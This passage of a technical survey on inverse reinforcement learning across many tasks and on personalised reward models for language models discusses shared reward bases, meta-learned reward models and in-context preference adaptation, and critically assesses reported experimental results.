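$$p(s_t)\le p(s_{t+1})+\zeta,\qquad p(s)=0\ \text{for expert states}$$

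With $\zeta=0.001$, a state three steps from an expert state can have a value of at most 0.003. If the policy finds a two-step route, the limit falls to 0.002. The largest values that satisfy the constraints therefore measure the shortest route found so far. The full reward is

$$d(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\,\big[p(s_t)-p(s_{t+1})\big]$$

With $\lambda=100$, the robot earns 0.1 for each step towards expert behaviour. The bracketed terms telescope over a run, so the robot can't accumulate reward by walking back and forth.

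The experiments covered a maze, block stacking and seven robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. The method had 200 demonstrations of each source task and 2 to 25 of each new task. It had the highest average success rate in eight of the nine tasks and beat the best alternative for each task by 24.7 percentage points on average.

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Liu and Zhang's method | 81.2% |
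| Copying, given a demonstration of the task | 40.7% |
| GAIL (adversarial imitation) | 35.9% |
| Adversarial IRL on all tasks | 26.1% |
| Distance to the goal along demonstrations | 19.0% |
| PEMIRL | 11.0% |

PEMIRL's figure is weak evidence about whether latent variables work. Liu and Zhang attribute it to PEMIRL having to learn every source task within a fixed training budget, although only performance on one new task was measured. PEMIRL was also the only method whose policy was not first trained to copy the demonstrations. Their method's lead over the other methods is more convincing, though it is uncertain for some tasks. On the door-locking task, its success rate was 57.6%, with a margin of error of 32 points, compared with 52.0% for copying the demonstrations.

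Without the source tasks, the method did about as well as the distance measure alone in most environments, which suggests that the discriminator is useful mainly because it learns from other tasks. In block stacking, performance rose as the number of source tasks grew from two to four, then levelled off. The main drawback is that the reward works only with the policy trained alongside it. It can't train a new policy from scratch, so it couldn't be used the way PEMIRL's reward was for the disabled Ant.

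### Demonstrations unlike the source tasks

Suppose every source task had a single destination, so PEMIRL's $m$ encodes a place, and a new owner wants the robot to patrol between two rooms. No value of $m$ gives a reward for patrolling, so better inference of $m$ wouldn't help. The inference network was also trained only on runs that each had one destination, so when it sees a patrol, it may output one of the two rooms with high confidence.

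More demonstrations of patrolling would not correct this, because PEMIRL's weights stay fixed on a new task. MandRIL, the gradient-based alternative, could adapt further by taking more steps. PEMIRL also doesn't reserve probability for new rewards, as a Dirichlet process does. Its user can still check the guess by computing the probability of the demonstrated actions under the policy for the inferred $m$. A much lower probability than for demonstrations of the source tasks suggests that the guess is wrong, though it doesn't reveal the right reward.

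Liu and Zhang's method depends less on the source tasks, because its distance measure learns from demonstrations of the new task and the robot's own practice on it. But if the discriminator wrongly scores a state in an unfamiliar task above the threshold of 0.8 or 0.9, the method adds that state to the set of expert states, and the distance measure then leads the robot to the wrong place.

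## Building every task's reward from a small shared basis

PEMIRL's networks can turn the latent variable $m$ into a reward in any way that helps during training. A stricter assumption is that every task's reward is a weighted sum of a few components, and that only the weights differ between tasks. With $N$ tasks and $k$ components,

$$R_i(s,a)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_{ij}\,b_j(s,a),\qquad k\ll N$$

A matrix with one row for each task's reward then has rank at most $k$, so researchers call the assumption *low rank*. The components $b_1,\dots,b_k$ form the shared *basis*.

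Suppose the household robot's reward has three features: distance from people, distance from the vase, and speed. One component, "caution", gives them weights of 2, 2 and 0. The other, "hurry", gives them weights of 0, −1 and 2, because people in a hurry worry less about the vase.

| Owner | Caution | Hurry | Weight on people | Weight on vase | Weight on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
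| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

If C made all the recordings before buying the vase, they show only C's weights on people (4) and speed (2). Only two parts caution and one part hurry fit these numbers, so the robot can infer that C's weight on the vase is 3. Gleave and Habryka's penalty treats each weight separately, so it would give 1.5, the average of A's and B's weights on the vase.

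A Gaussian prior with a full covariance matrix could also learn that the three weights are correlated. A shared basis is the extreme case, in which the prior has no variance outside $k$ directions. No number of demonstrations can move a task's reward out of those directions, so an error in the basis affects every task. If all owners had the same weight on a single component, that component would be the common reward of repeated IRL. If each owner used exactly one component at full weight, the owners would fall into groups, as in clustering.

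The assumption reduces the number of values the robot has to learn from 21,700 (a hundred rewards with 217 feature weights each) to 1,585 (five components with 217 weights each, plus five weights for each of the hundred rewards). But the rewards alone don't determine the components. C's reward is the sum of A's and B's, so A's and B's rewards would work just as well as a basis. Names like "caution" are therefore only an interpretation of the components.

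### Learning the basis one task at a time

Kumar and Daumé (2012), in *Learning Task Grouping and Overlap in Multi-Task Learning*, added the assumption that most of a task's weights are zero. Two tasks then share information only through the components they both use. Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton (2018), in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to IRL with tasks that arrive in sequence, as when a robot learns to load the dishwasher and later to set the table.

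Their algorithm, ELIRL (Efficient Lifelong IRL), keeps the components as the columns of a matrix $L$ and the weights of task $t$ in a vector $s_t$, so the task's reward weights are $Ls_t$. It handles each new task in four steps:

1. Run ordinary maximum entropy IRL on the new demonstrations alone, which gives a first estimate $\alpha_t$ of the reward weights.
2. Simulate routes under $\alpha_t$ and compute the covariance matrix $H_t$ of their feature totals.
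3. Choose the $s_t$ that minimises $(\alpha_t-Ls_t)^\top H_t(\alpha_t-Ls_t)+\mu\lVert s_t\rVert_1$. The last term is $\mu$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and it pushes most of them to zero.
4. Adjust $L$ to reduce the average of this loss over all tasks so far, plus a penalty on the size of $L$.

The matrix $H_t$ measures how precisely the demonstrations determine each reward weight. For owner C, its entries for the vase are zero, so a mismatch between $\alpha_t$ and $Ls_t$ on that feature is not penalized. The other two features determine $s_t$, and the vase entry of $Ls_t$ then gives the missing weight.

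Steps 3 and 4 replace the log-likelihood of a task's demonstrations with a quadratic approximation around $\alpha_t$. The algorithm therefore never needs old demonstrations again, and the computation required to add a task does not grow with the number of earlier ones. However, Mendez and colleagues average the log-likelihood over each task's demonstrations, so a task with two demonstrations influences $L$ as much as one with two hundred.

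Every change to $L$ changes $Ls_t$ for the earlier tasks, so learning to set the table can improve the reward for loading the dishwasher. It can also make that reward worse, because the old $s_t$ was chosen to suit the old $L$. To prevent this, the robot can repeat step 3, which takes almost no time, before it returns to an old task.

### A hundred grids and a hundred drivers

Mendez and colleagues tested ELIRL in two simulations with 100 tasks each. Objectworld is a 32-by-32 grid of coloured objects, each of which gives a constant reward in the 5-by-5 square around it. In each task, two to four colours affected the reward, with random values from −10 to 5. In the other simulation, drivers on a three-lane highway preferred the left or right lane and one of two speeds, each with a random strength. The learner received 32 demonstrations per task in Objectworld and 256 on the highway, each 16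 steps long.

ELIRL learned the basis from 10 to 100 tasks and was then tested on all 100 in newly generated environments. Once it had learned from enough tasks, its rewards were more accurate than those from maximum entropy IRL alone, and policies trained on them performed better. With refitted weights, ELIRL also beat the Gaussian process method of Levine and colleagues. That method took 1,008 seconds per Objectworld task, compared with about 17 for ELIRL and 16.6 for maximum entropy IRL.

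Each plotted Objectworld component represented the squares around one or a few colours. The rewards learned for earlier tasks tended to improve as later tasks refined the basis. Refitting the weights increased these gains and reduced negative transfer to the earliest tasks.

The clustering method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues was too slow for the full Objectworld, so Mendez and colleagues compared it with ELIRL on 30 tasks in an 8-by-8 grid, with five demonstrations per task. ELIRL learned more accurate rewards and took 1.1 seconds per task, compared with 1,239 for clustering. Clustering suits these tasks poorly because they combine the same colours in different proportions rather than falling into groups.

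Both simulations suit ELIRL because their true rewards are combinations of a few colours, lanes and speeds. None of the demonstrations came from people. In the published NIPS reviews of *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), one reviewer doubted that the method would work with real users, because it needed 32 or 256 demonstrations per task and dozens of tasks. This is a serious objection to a method meant to reduce the number of demonstrations.

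The same reviewer asked what happens if dropping an object is bad when the robot carries a tray but good when it throws something in the bin. The two tasks can share one "dropping" component and give it weights of opposite sign. If both situations occur within one task, though, no choice of weights works unless the features distinguish the bin from the floor.

Another reviewer asked how to choose $k$, which Mendez and colleagues had set from their knowledge of the simulations. *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2022) does not fix $k$ in advance. Its method, FLAIR, first tries to reproduce each new demonstration with a weighted average of its existing policies' actions. If the result is not close enough, FLAIR trains a new policy and reward, and keeps them if they do better than the weighted average. After 100 demonstrations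 in one simulation, it had about eleven policies.

FLAIR mixes actions, which is riskier than mixing rewards. If one policy passes the hall table on the left and another passes it on the right, their average runs into the table. The closeness check should detect this, but FLAIR then has to train another policy. FLAIR also worked on a physical table tennis robot, where users rated it higher than learning from scratch, both for playing the stroke and for matching their style.

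### Low rank in choices instead of rewards

A learner that observes rewards can look for low-rank structure in them. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Guo and Moothedath, 2026) does this for tasks that share an environment, using rewards that the learner collects as it explores. In IRL, the learner sees only choices, so *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) assumes low-rank structure in the choices instead.

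They want to predict how people with different preferences will adapt when their shared environment changes, as when a city closes a train line. For each task $i$, they compare the probability of every action with that of a fixed reference action $a_0$:

$$\Theta_{i,(s,a)}=\log\frac{\pi_i(a\mid s)}{\pi_i(a_0\mid s)}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a)$$

These log-ratios are called logits. If an owner takes the detour with probability 0.73 and the straight route with probability 0.27, the detour's logit is $\log(0.73/0.27)=1$. Under the exponential behaviour model with $c=1$, this is also the difference between the two Q-values.

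Low-rank rewards don't guarantee low-rank logits. Doubling how much an owner cares about speed doesn't just double the Q-values, because it also changes the routes the owner will take later. Tran and colleagues therefore describe the low-rank assumption as an approximation.

Its advantage is that a designer can test it without knowing any true rewards, by fitting the model with several values of $k$ and seeing which gives the highest probability to held-back choices. A harder and more relevant test would hold back all of one owner's visits to a room and check whether the model can predict them from the other owners' behaviour there.

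Tran and colleagues varied the number of components, $k$, in their simulations and measured how well the method recovered rewards. Accuracy declined gradually with too few components, and extra ones did little harm. In a simulated recommender system, accuracy levelled off at four components, the number of features in the true rewards. In two other simulations it kept rising beyond four, so the four components they used in their main experiments were probably too few for those simulations.

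The method fits the weights and components together on the pooled choices from all the tasks, penalising large values of either. This penalty also favours a low rank. The fit needs no reward features, simulator or model of the original environment.

### From choices to rewards with k planning problems

The next step builds on GenPQR, a single-task method from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025). GenPQR assumes the maximum causal entropy model of behaviour, which adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. Under that model, one reward that explains any policy $\pi$ perfectly is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$. The action probabilities in each state sum to one, so every state has a value of $\log 1=0$ under this reward. Future values therefore don't affect the choice of action, and the best policy is $\pi$.

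This reward is useless in a changed environment, since it only tells the robot to copy the old behaviour. All the other rewards that explain the policy differ from it by the terms that telescope along a route, which the first section described. GenPQR selects one of them with a normalisation, for example that the rewards of the available actions average zero in every state. With that choice, the reward follows from two equations:

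$$Q(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,\bar Q(s'),\qquad r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\bar Q(s)$$

Here $\bar Q(s)$ is the unweighted average of $Q(s,a)$ over the actions. If the final choice is between the detour and the straight route, the log-probabilities are −0.31 for the detour and −1.31 for the straight route. Subtracting their average, −0.81, gives rewards of 0.5 and −0.5.

These equations are linear because they average over actions, whereas ordinary planning takes the maximum. If one log-policy is the sum of two others, its reward is the sum of their rewards. The learner can therefore solve the equations once for each component $\phi_j$ and combine the resulting rewards with the weights $w_{ij}$. For 128 tasks and four components, it solves them four times instead of 128. Finding each person's best policy in a changed environment still requires solving a separate planning problem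 for each person, because that step involves a maximum or its smoothed equivalent.

The components add up to the logits, but the equations need log-probabilities, which are the logits minus a normalising term, $\log\sum_a\exp\Theta_{i,(s,a)}$. This term is not linear in the task's weights, so an exact calculation would again require solving the equations separately for each task. Tran and colleagues leave the term out, which gives too much reward to actions that lead to states where the term is large. The error disappears if all actions lead to the same next states.

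They compared this shortcut with the exact calculation in twelve conditions. Each gave better rewards in five, and the other two showed no clear difference. With only five to eight tasks, the exact version took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long. All their main experiments use the shortcut, but their mathematical guarantees cover only the exact version.

The normalisation is a bigger concern. Suppose an owner dislikes having the robot in the nursery, whatever it does there. A reward that averages zero over the actions in each state can't represent this directly, so it penalises the steps that lead into the nursery. That makes no difference while the layout stays the same, but if the nursery door is moved, the penalty stays on the step that used to lead inside and the new entrance has none.

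van der Laan and colleagues prove that the choice of normalisation doesn't affect comparisons between policies while the environment and discount factor stay the same. It can affect predictions for a new environment, which is exactly what Tran and colleagues want to make. They assume that every task's true reward satisfies the same known normalisation, and list relaxing this assumption as future work. Observing each person in sufficiently different environments would remove the need for a normalisation, by the result of Cao and colleagues.

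### Which tasks have to visit a state

Sharing a basis lets the robot infer what an owner would do in places that only other owners have visited. Suppose the weights from the first example also describe the three owners' choices, with (1, 0) for A, (1, 1) for B, and (2, 1) for C. At the nursery door, A's logit for a detour is 1 and B's is −2. C's weights are the sum of A's and B's, so C's logit is −1, and C would take the detour with probability 0.27, even if C has never recorded a run there.

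If the only visitors were A and an owner with weights 2 and 0, the robot would learn about the first component at the door but nothing about the second. More visits by the same two owners would not help. Together, the tasks that visit a state must span all the shared directions. Each task must also visit enough informative states elsewhere to reveal its own weights.

Visitors with nearly identical weights are also a problem. If one visitor's weights are (1, 0) and another's are (1, 0.1), the robot has to estimate the second component by dividing the difference between their logits by 0.1, which multiplies any noise in that difference by ten.

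Tran and colleagues summarise coverage in one number, $c_0$, which is zero if the demonstrations leave some plausible error in the logits undetected. When $c_0$ is positive, they prove that the error in the logits falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ observed choices, and that their bound on this error grows with $\sqrt k$ and $1/c_0$. In their example with two tasks and two states, the demonstrations for one task never visit one of the states, but $c_0$ is still positive and the method recovers everything with enough data.

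The constants in the bound are so large that, if logits in that example lie between −1 and 1, it takes trillions of observations to guarantee a total error below 1 with 95% confidence. The bound is useful for showing what the error depends on, but not for deciding how much data to collect. In simulations, the error changed with the number of observations and states at about the predicted rate.

Tran and colleagues deleted observations from selected states to test whether direction matters and not just the amount of data. In one group of states, they removed data from the tasks that contributed most to the best-covered direction. In a control group, they removed equally many observations without regard to direction, and they left a third group intact. When they refitted the model, the error in the best-covered direction grew with the amount of data removed from the targeted tasks. Compared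 with the control group, the extra error was mostly in that direction. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because the control group lost just as much data.

### Rewards in states a task never visited

The main experiments used three simulations. In FourRooms, an agent collects coloured objects and sees only its surroundings. Highway is a driving simulation with continuous positions and speeds. In RecSim, a recommender system offers users items on four topics, and users lose interest in a topic after five to eight clicks. None of the methods had access to the true reward features.

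For 128 tasks, the table gives the correlation between learned and true rewards in states that a task never visited but other tasks did. Separate inference runs GenPQR on each task alone, and clustering is a four-group version of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' method.

| Simulation | Choices per task | Shared basis | Separate inference | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 100 | 0.84 | −0.10 | 0.82 |
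| Highway | 500 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| FourRooms | 100 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| FourRooms | 500 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| RecSim | 100 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| RecSim | 500 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

The shared basis beat separate inference everywhere. The margin was widest on Highway with little data and in RecSim with any amount of data. RecSim's users lose interest in their favourite topics, so they rarely reach some states, and more data from the same user can't fill those gaps.

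Clustering matched the shared basis only on Highway with many drivers. With 8 drivers and 100 choices each, it scored 0.30 and the shared basis scored 0.88. The shared basis did not get more accurate as the number of tasks rose from 8 to 128, so eight tasks seem to have been enough to learn four components.

These scores depend on which tasks the designer includes. The RecSim users in the table had randomly mixed interests. When four users instead liked one topic each and four liked two topics equally, the correlation for the shared basis at 100 choices per user was 0.40 rather than 0.74. Tran and colleagues also converted the true rewards to the assumed normalisation before comparing them, so the correlations don't test whether that normalisation is right.

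With the shared basis, computing time grew roughly as $N^{0.21}$, where $N$ is the number of tasks. Going from 8 to 128 tasks therefore multiplied computing time by about 1.8, while the time for separate inference grew about sixteenfold. At 128 tasks, the shared basis was 13 times as fast as separate GenPQR on Highway, 6 times as fast on FourRooms and 4 times as fast on RecSim.

A designer can save more time by learning the basis from some tasks, fixing it, and fitting only $k$ weights for each new task. The basis then serves as a shared prior for later tasks, so it must already be good when they arrive. With a shared basis, increasing the number of source tasks from 8 to 128 raised the correlation on new tasks by about 0.15, while with clustering the same increase lowered it by 0.25.

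### Predicting behaviour after a change

The last experiment tested whether the method achieves its purpose of predicting behaviour in a changed environment. Tran and colleagues made RecSim offer each user's favourite topic less and less often, which pushed users into states they had rarely visited. They then computed the best policy for each learned reward and measured what share of the maximum true reward it earned.

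The shared basis did best at every level of change. Copying the original behaviour was competitive when nothing changed but got worse as the environment changed more. For every additional 10% of time that users spent in states they had not visited before, separate GenPQR lost 17.6 percentage points of the maximum and IQ-Learn, another single-task method, lost 17.1. The shared basis showed no clear loss, with an estimated change of +2.6 points (95% confidence interval −3.2 to 8.3).

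They ran this test only in RecSim because, in the other two simulations, ordinary behaviour already covered most of what mattered for the rewards, and inexact planning would have made the results less clear. RecSim is therefore the simulation where sharing could help most. All the data in these experiments were synthetic, and RecSim's users chose exactly as the behaviour model assumes, which real viewers may not do.

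## Reward models that adapt to individual users

Developers of language models learn what people want mostly by asking them to pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to score answers from many such choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. If people want different things from the same chatbot, each person is a separate task, and a new user may supply only a handful of comparisons.

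### The Bradley–Terry model

Most of these reward models use the Bradley–Terry model. If user $u$ sees answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$, the probability of choosing the first is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x,u)=\sigma\big(r_u(x,y_1)-r_u(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

This is the exponential behaviour model with two actions and $c=1$, so a reward difference of 1 again gives the better answer a 0.73 probability of being chosen. Choosing an answer does not lead to new states, so the learner has no planning problem. Training minimises the sum of $-\log\sigma(r^+-r^-)$ over all comparisons, where $r^+$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r^-$ the score of the rejected one.

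Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt does not change the result of this formula. Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerSPL* that this is harmless for ranking answers to one prompt, but it means that scores for different prompts are not comparable.

### One reward for everyone, or one each

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. If everyone chooses consistently, the single reward that best fits the pooled choices is higher for direct answers by $\ln(0.6/0.4)=0.41$. A chatbot trained to maximise this reward gives direct answers to everyone, including the 40% who prefer caveats.

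Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, derive a lower bound on this misfit. For a single pair of answers, suppose each of $K$ groups makes up at least a fraction $\rho$ of the population, and the groups choose the first answer with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$. The expected log loss of a common reward then exceeds that of a model that knows each user's group by at least $2\rho K\,\mathrm{Var}(p_1,\dots,p_K)$. For two equal groups with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, the bound is 0.107 and the actual excess is 0.111. The printed theorem instead averages each group's probabilities over random pairs before taking the variance. If both answers are independent draws from the same chatbot, that average is one half for every group and the bound is zero, so the result is informative only when applied to each pair separately.

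Training a separate model for each person fails in the opposite way. In several of the experiments below, the reward model scores an answer from 4,096 numbers that a pretrained network computes. With a separate weight on each number, the model can usually fit six comparisons perfectly, whichever of the 64 possible patterns of choices the user makes, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it has learned what the user wants.

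*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) compared a shared basis of the kind described in the last section with a common reward for all users and a separate model for each user. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, the shared basis ranked responses 10–15% better than the common reward, measured by AUC-ROC. The separate models did poorly and needed about 25 times as much data to match the shared basis.

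Separate models do well when each user supplies plenty of data. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. Separate models came second, and the best shared model beat them by up to 6%. The differences between methods also depended on how much users disagreed. Among five annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts, a majority vote matched 81–87% of each person's choices, and nearly all the methods performed about equally.

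### Meta Reward Modeling

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), which combines a shared basis with the two-loop training that MandRIL uses. The inner loop adapts only a user's weights on the base rewards. The outer loop learns the base rewards and a common starting point for the weights.

Each round of training uses a small batch of users. For each user $i$, MRM takes one gradient step on 10% of that user's comparisons and computes the loss $L_i$ of the adapted reward on the other 90%. It then updates the shared parts to reduce these losses, giving more weight to users with high losses. For a new user, MRM takes one gradient step on all the comparisons the user has supplied, without updating the shared parts.

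The main experiments use two base rewards because adding more made no clear difference. A user's ranking of answers depends only on the direction of the vector of two weights, so a single angle has to describe every difference between users' rankings.

The extra weight is meant for users whom the average fits badly. Each loss is multiplied by

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{L_i-\tau}{\gamma}\right)$$

where the threshold $\tau$ is a quantile of the losses in the batch and $\gamma$ controls how sharply the weight rises. Cai and colleagues use the median and $\gamma=0.5$, with two users per batch. If the losses are 0.4 and 0.9 and the threshold is halfway between them, the weights are 0.38 and 0.62. Concentrating on the hardest 10% of users lowered overall accuracy and did not help the worst-served users either. One possible reason is that a high loss can come from unusual preferences or from careless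 choices, and the formula treats both alike.

### What MRM gained with real users

In PRISM, 1,287 people rated responses in their conversations with language models. They averaged six conversations each, half of which served as test data, so each method had about three from which to learn a new user's preferences. In the Reddit dataset, 40 human annotators compared summaries. Cai and colleagues used 100 comparisons from each training user and 50 from each new one. The table shows how often each method predicted new users' choices correctly, averaged over 20 random splits.

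| Method | PRISM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model, no further training | 60.1% | 64.5% |
| Common Bradley–Terry reward | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| GPO (reads the user's earlier choices) | 64.2% | 68.0% |
| VPL (infers a latent variable for the user) | 64.0% | 67.7% |
| PAL (mixes a few prototype users) | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| LoRe (shared basis, no meta-learning) | 63.1% | 68.6% |
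| SynthesizeMe (writes a description of the user) | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| MRM | 65.2% | 69.6% |

MRM did best, but it beat the common reward by only 1.0 point on PRISM and 1.8 on Reddit. On PRISM, two of the other five personalised methods did clearly worse than the common reward, and none did clearly better.

It's also uncertain how much of MRM's gain comes from adapting to the user. Cai and colleagues take the inner step with Adam, whose first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size. On PRISM that rate is 0.001, so the step may barely change a user's reward unless the base rewards are large. Accuracy rose as new users supplied more examples, which suggests that adaptation has some effect. But none of the ablations tests the shared starting weights without adaptation, so they can't separate the benefit of personalising from that of a better common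 reward.

In a version of MRM with an older pretrained model, accuracy for the worst-served 10% of new PRISM users was 37.9%, which is below chance. Without the extra weight on difficult users, it was 37.2%. This group is selected for its low scores, so its average partly reflects bad luck. If every user had ten test comparisons and the model were 65% accurate for everyone, the worst tenth, fifth and half of users would average about 37%, 44% and 53%, close to the reported 37.9%, 43.9% and 53.2%. The reported figures are therefore weak evidence that MRM serves some people systematically worse than others.

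Xu, Wei and colleagues later retested MRM alongside their own method. On Reddit, MRM again reached 69.8% for new users, and its lead over the common reward grew to 5.5 points, mainly because the common reward in this retest scored only 64.3%. On Chatbot Arena, where real people compare chatbots' answers, each new user supplied 12 comparisons. MRM scored 77.2% and the common reward 78.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

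PerSPL supplements labelled pairs of answers with a pool of answers that nobody has compared. To make scores comparable across prompts, it pushes the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. It then estimates which of the uncompared answers each user would like, and trains on the high-confidence estimates. PerSPL scored 70.1% on Reddit and 81.0% on Chatbot Arena.

### Reading preferences in context

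MRM changes a few weights for each user. Two other methods keep all weights fixed and include the user's earlier comparisons in the model's input. Like PEMIRL's inference network, these models learn during training how to draw conclusions from examples.

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a language model to read $N$ example comparisons and then give each new answer a utility $u$ and a confidence score. The utilities determine the Bradley–Terry probability $\mu=\sigma(u_1-u_2)$ that the user prefers the first answer, and the confidence scores determine a concentration $\kappa$. Together, $\mu$ and $\kappa$ define a Beta distribution over the preference probability, $\text{Beta}(\mu\kappa,(1-\mu)\kappa)$. Training maximises the expected log-probability of the observed choice, minus a penalty of $\lambda/N$ times this distribution's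 divergence from a uniform Beta prior.

The prior therefore loses influence as examples are added. Suppose that, given the examples, the user would pick the first answer with probability $p$. The training objective is then best satisfied by

$$\text{Beta}\Big(1+\frac{pN}{\lambda},\;1+\frac{(1-p)N}{\lambda}\Big)$$

Hong and colleagues prove the case $p=1$. With their $\lambda=0.1$, the prior counts as two observations, while the evidence counts as ten with one example and 160 with sixteen. The optimal concentration, $2+N/\lambda$, depends only on the number of examples. An ideally trained model would therefore output the same concentration whether the examples fully determined the answer or were irrelevant to it.

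The uniform prior pulls predictions towards indifference, not towards the majority preference. The network weights, trained on a large public collection of comparisons, encode typical preferences.

On RM-Bench, a benchmark covering chat, safety, code and mathematics, the adaptive model's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 67.6% with eight and 70.8% with 64. A fixed Bradley–Terry reward scored 70.2% with no examples, so the adaptive model needed 64 to match it on ordinary preferences.

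Adaptation was much more useful when preferences were unusual. Hong and colleagues reversed the labels in two safety and helpfulness datasets so that the examples favoured harmful or dishonest answers. The model followed the reversed preference more closely as examples were added, with up to 89% accuracy, whereas a fixed reward cannot adapt in this way. The "users" in these tests were datasets or reversed labels, not people. A reversed dataset is also an easy kind of unusual user to adapt to, since every example reflects the same reversal.

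The reversed test also shows a danger, because a reward model that can learn any preference can learn harmful ones. Dong and colleagues found that fine-tuning a reward model on individual simulated users lowered its scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%.

### When more comparisons don't remove the error

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simple in-context learner can remain wrong about some users no matter how many comparisons it is given. The learner represents each comparison by the difference $\tilde\phi$ between the two answers' features and the user's choice $z$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. It averages $z\tilde\phi$ over the user's comparisons and multiplies the average by a matrix learned from other users.

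Suppose there is one feature, and it always differs by $+1$ or $-1$ between the two answers. For a user with reward weight $\theta$, the long-run average of the chosen answer's feature minus the rejected answer's is $\tanh(\theta/2)$. If the training users all have $\theta=1$, this average is 0.46, and the learner has to multiply it by 2.16 to recover the correct weight. A new user with $\theta=4$ has an average of 0.96, so the learner estimates a weight of only 2.09. It then predicts that this user picks the better answer 89% of the time, when the true rate is 98%. With several features, the same compression can also distort their relative weights and change which answer the learner ranks higher.

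Sun and colleagues' theorem covers only a single layer with a fixed linear map, although they describe adaptation from comparisons alone as fundamentally impossible, even for expressive models. In the example, a learner that applied the inverse of $\tanh$ would recover $\theta=4$ exactly. Ordinary logistic regression on enough varied comparisons from one user would also recover it.

Their remedy is to record how long people take to choose, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. In a standard model of decision-making, the reward difference equals the average choice divided by twice the average response time. For a reward difference of $\theta=4$, these averages are 0.964 and 0.1205, and the formula correctly gives $0.964/(2 \times 0.1205) = 4$. However, the proof requires averages over many people with the same reward, and a single user supplies only one noisy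 response time per comparison.

In simulations with a small language model, GPT-2, accuracy fell from 92.5% for familiar kinds of user to 69.4% for a new kind. With response times, it fell only from 90.5% to 87.5%. Sun and colleagues then used real choices by 42 people, who picked between pairs of foods knowing they would receive one of the pair at random. They held out a small group as a new kind of user:

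| Comparisons read | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

These results are encouraging, but they are about food, not language-model answers. The model also received participants' earlier ratings of every food, so it started with a lot of information about each person's tastes.

### MiCRo: a mixture with a router

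Shen and colleagues also use the idea of a few kinds of preference. Their method, MiCRo, learns $K$ reward functions and a router network that weights them according to the prompt. The same person can therefore draw on different rewards for a joke and for a medical question, whereas clustering assigns each demonstration to one group.

The first stage fits the rewards and router to comparisons without labels for the kind of preference. The second stage adds a description of what the user wants, such as "scientific rigor", and retrains the router on 50 labelled comparisons per criterion. For each comparison, it multiplies the current weight of reward $k$ by $p_k^{1/\tau}$, where $p_k$ is the probability that reward $k$ gives to the observed choice, and trains the router to output the rescaled weights. With $\tau=1$, this is Bayes' rule for the group labels. New users then supply a description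 instead of comparisons.

The datasets were HelpSteer2, with five rating criteria, and RPR, with nine. The first four methods used the same 3-billion-parameter base model, and ArmoRM used a larger one.

| Method | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Common reward | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with fixed weights | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| HyRe (16 labelled test comparisons per criterion) | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| MiCRo | 78.3% | 82.2% |
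| ArmoRM (detailed ratings in training) | 71.1% | 84.0% |

The common reward's accuracy on RPR varied widely between criteria. It was right 88% of the time about humour but only 33% of the time about scientific rigour and 42% about factual accuracy. MiCRo raised the figures for the last two criteria to 81% and 86%, but its accuracy on storytelling was lower, at 75% compared with 84%. Setting the weights on MiCRo's rewards from 16 labelled comparisons per criterion, instead of with the router, raised its average accuracy on RPR to 89.7%.

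As with the Beta model, the "users" were criteria, and the descriptions were partly synthetic. Real users rarely say exactly which criterion they are applying.

### Users unlike the majority

A small mixture model illustrates how adaptation helps a user with rare preferences. Suppose 85% of users prefer direct answers by a reward difference of 1, and 15% prefer cautious ones by the same amount. A learner given this information starts each new user at odds of 85 to 15 in favour of "direct". As with the robot's detours, each choice shifts these odds by a factor of 2.7, so cautious choices have to outnumber direct ones by at least two before "cautious" becomes the more likely preference.

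Users who prefer caution choose the cautious answer only 73% of the time. The learner is wrong about all of these users after one comparison, but right about 71% of them after four and about 90% after ten. A common reward would always be wrong about them. However, the learner also misjudges 6% of the majority after four comparisons, and these results assume it has the exact prior and behaviour model, which no real system does.

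*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in two datasets of simulated users. In Personal-LLM, the minority was the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support in the population. In DSP, the minority was three types of user, each making up 5% of the population. The table gives the accuracy for each group.

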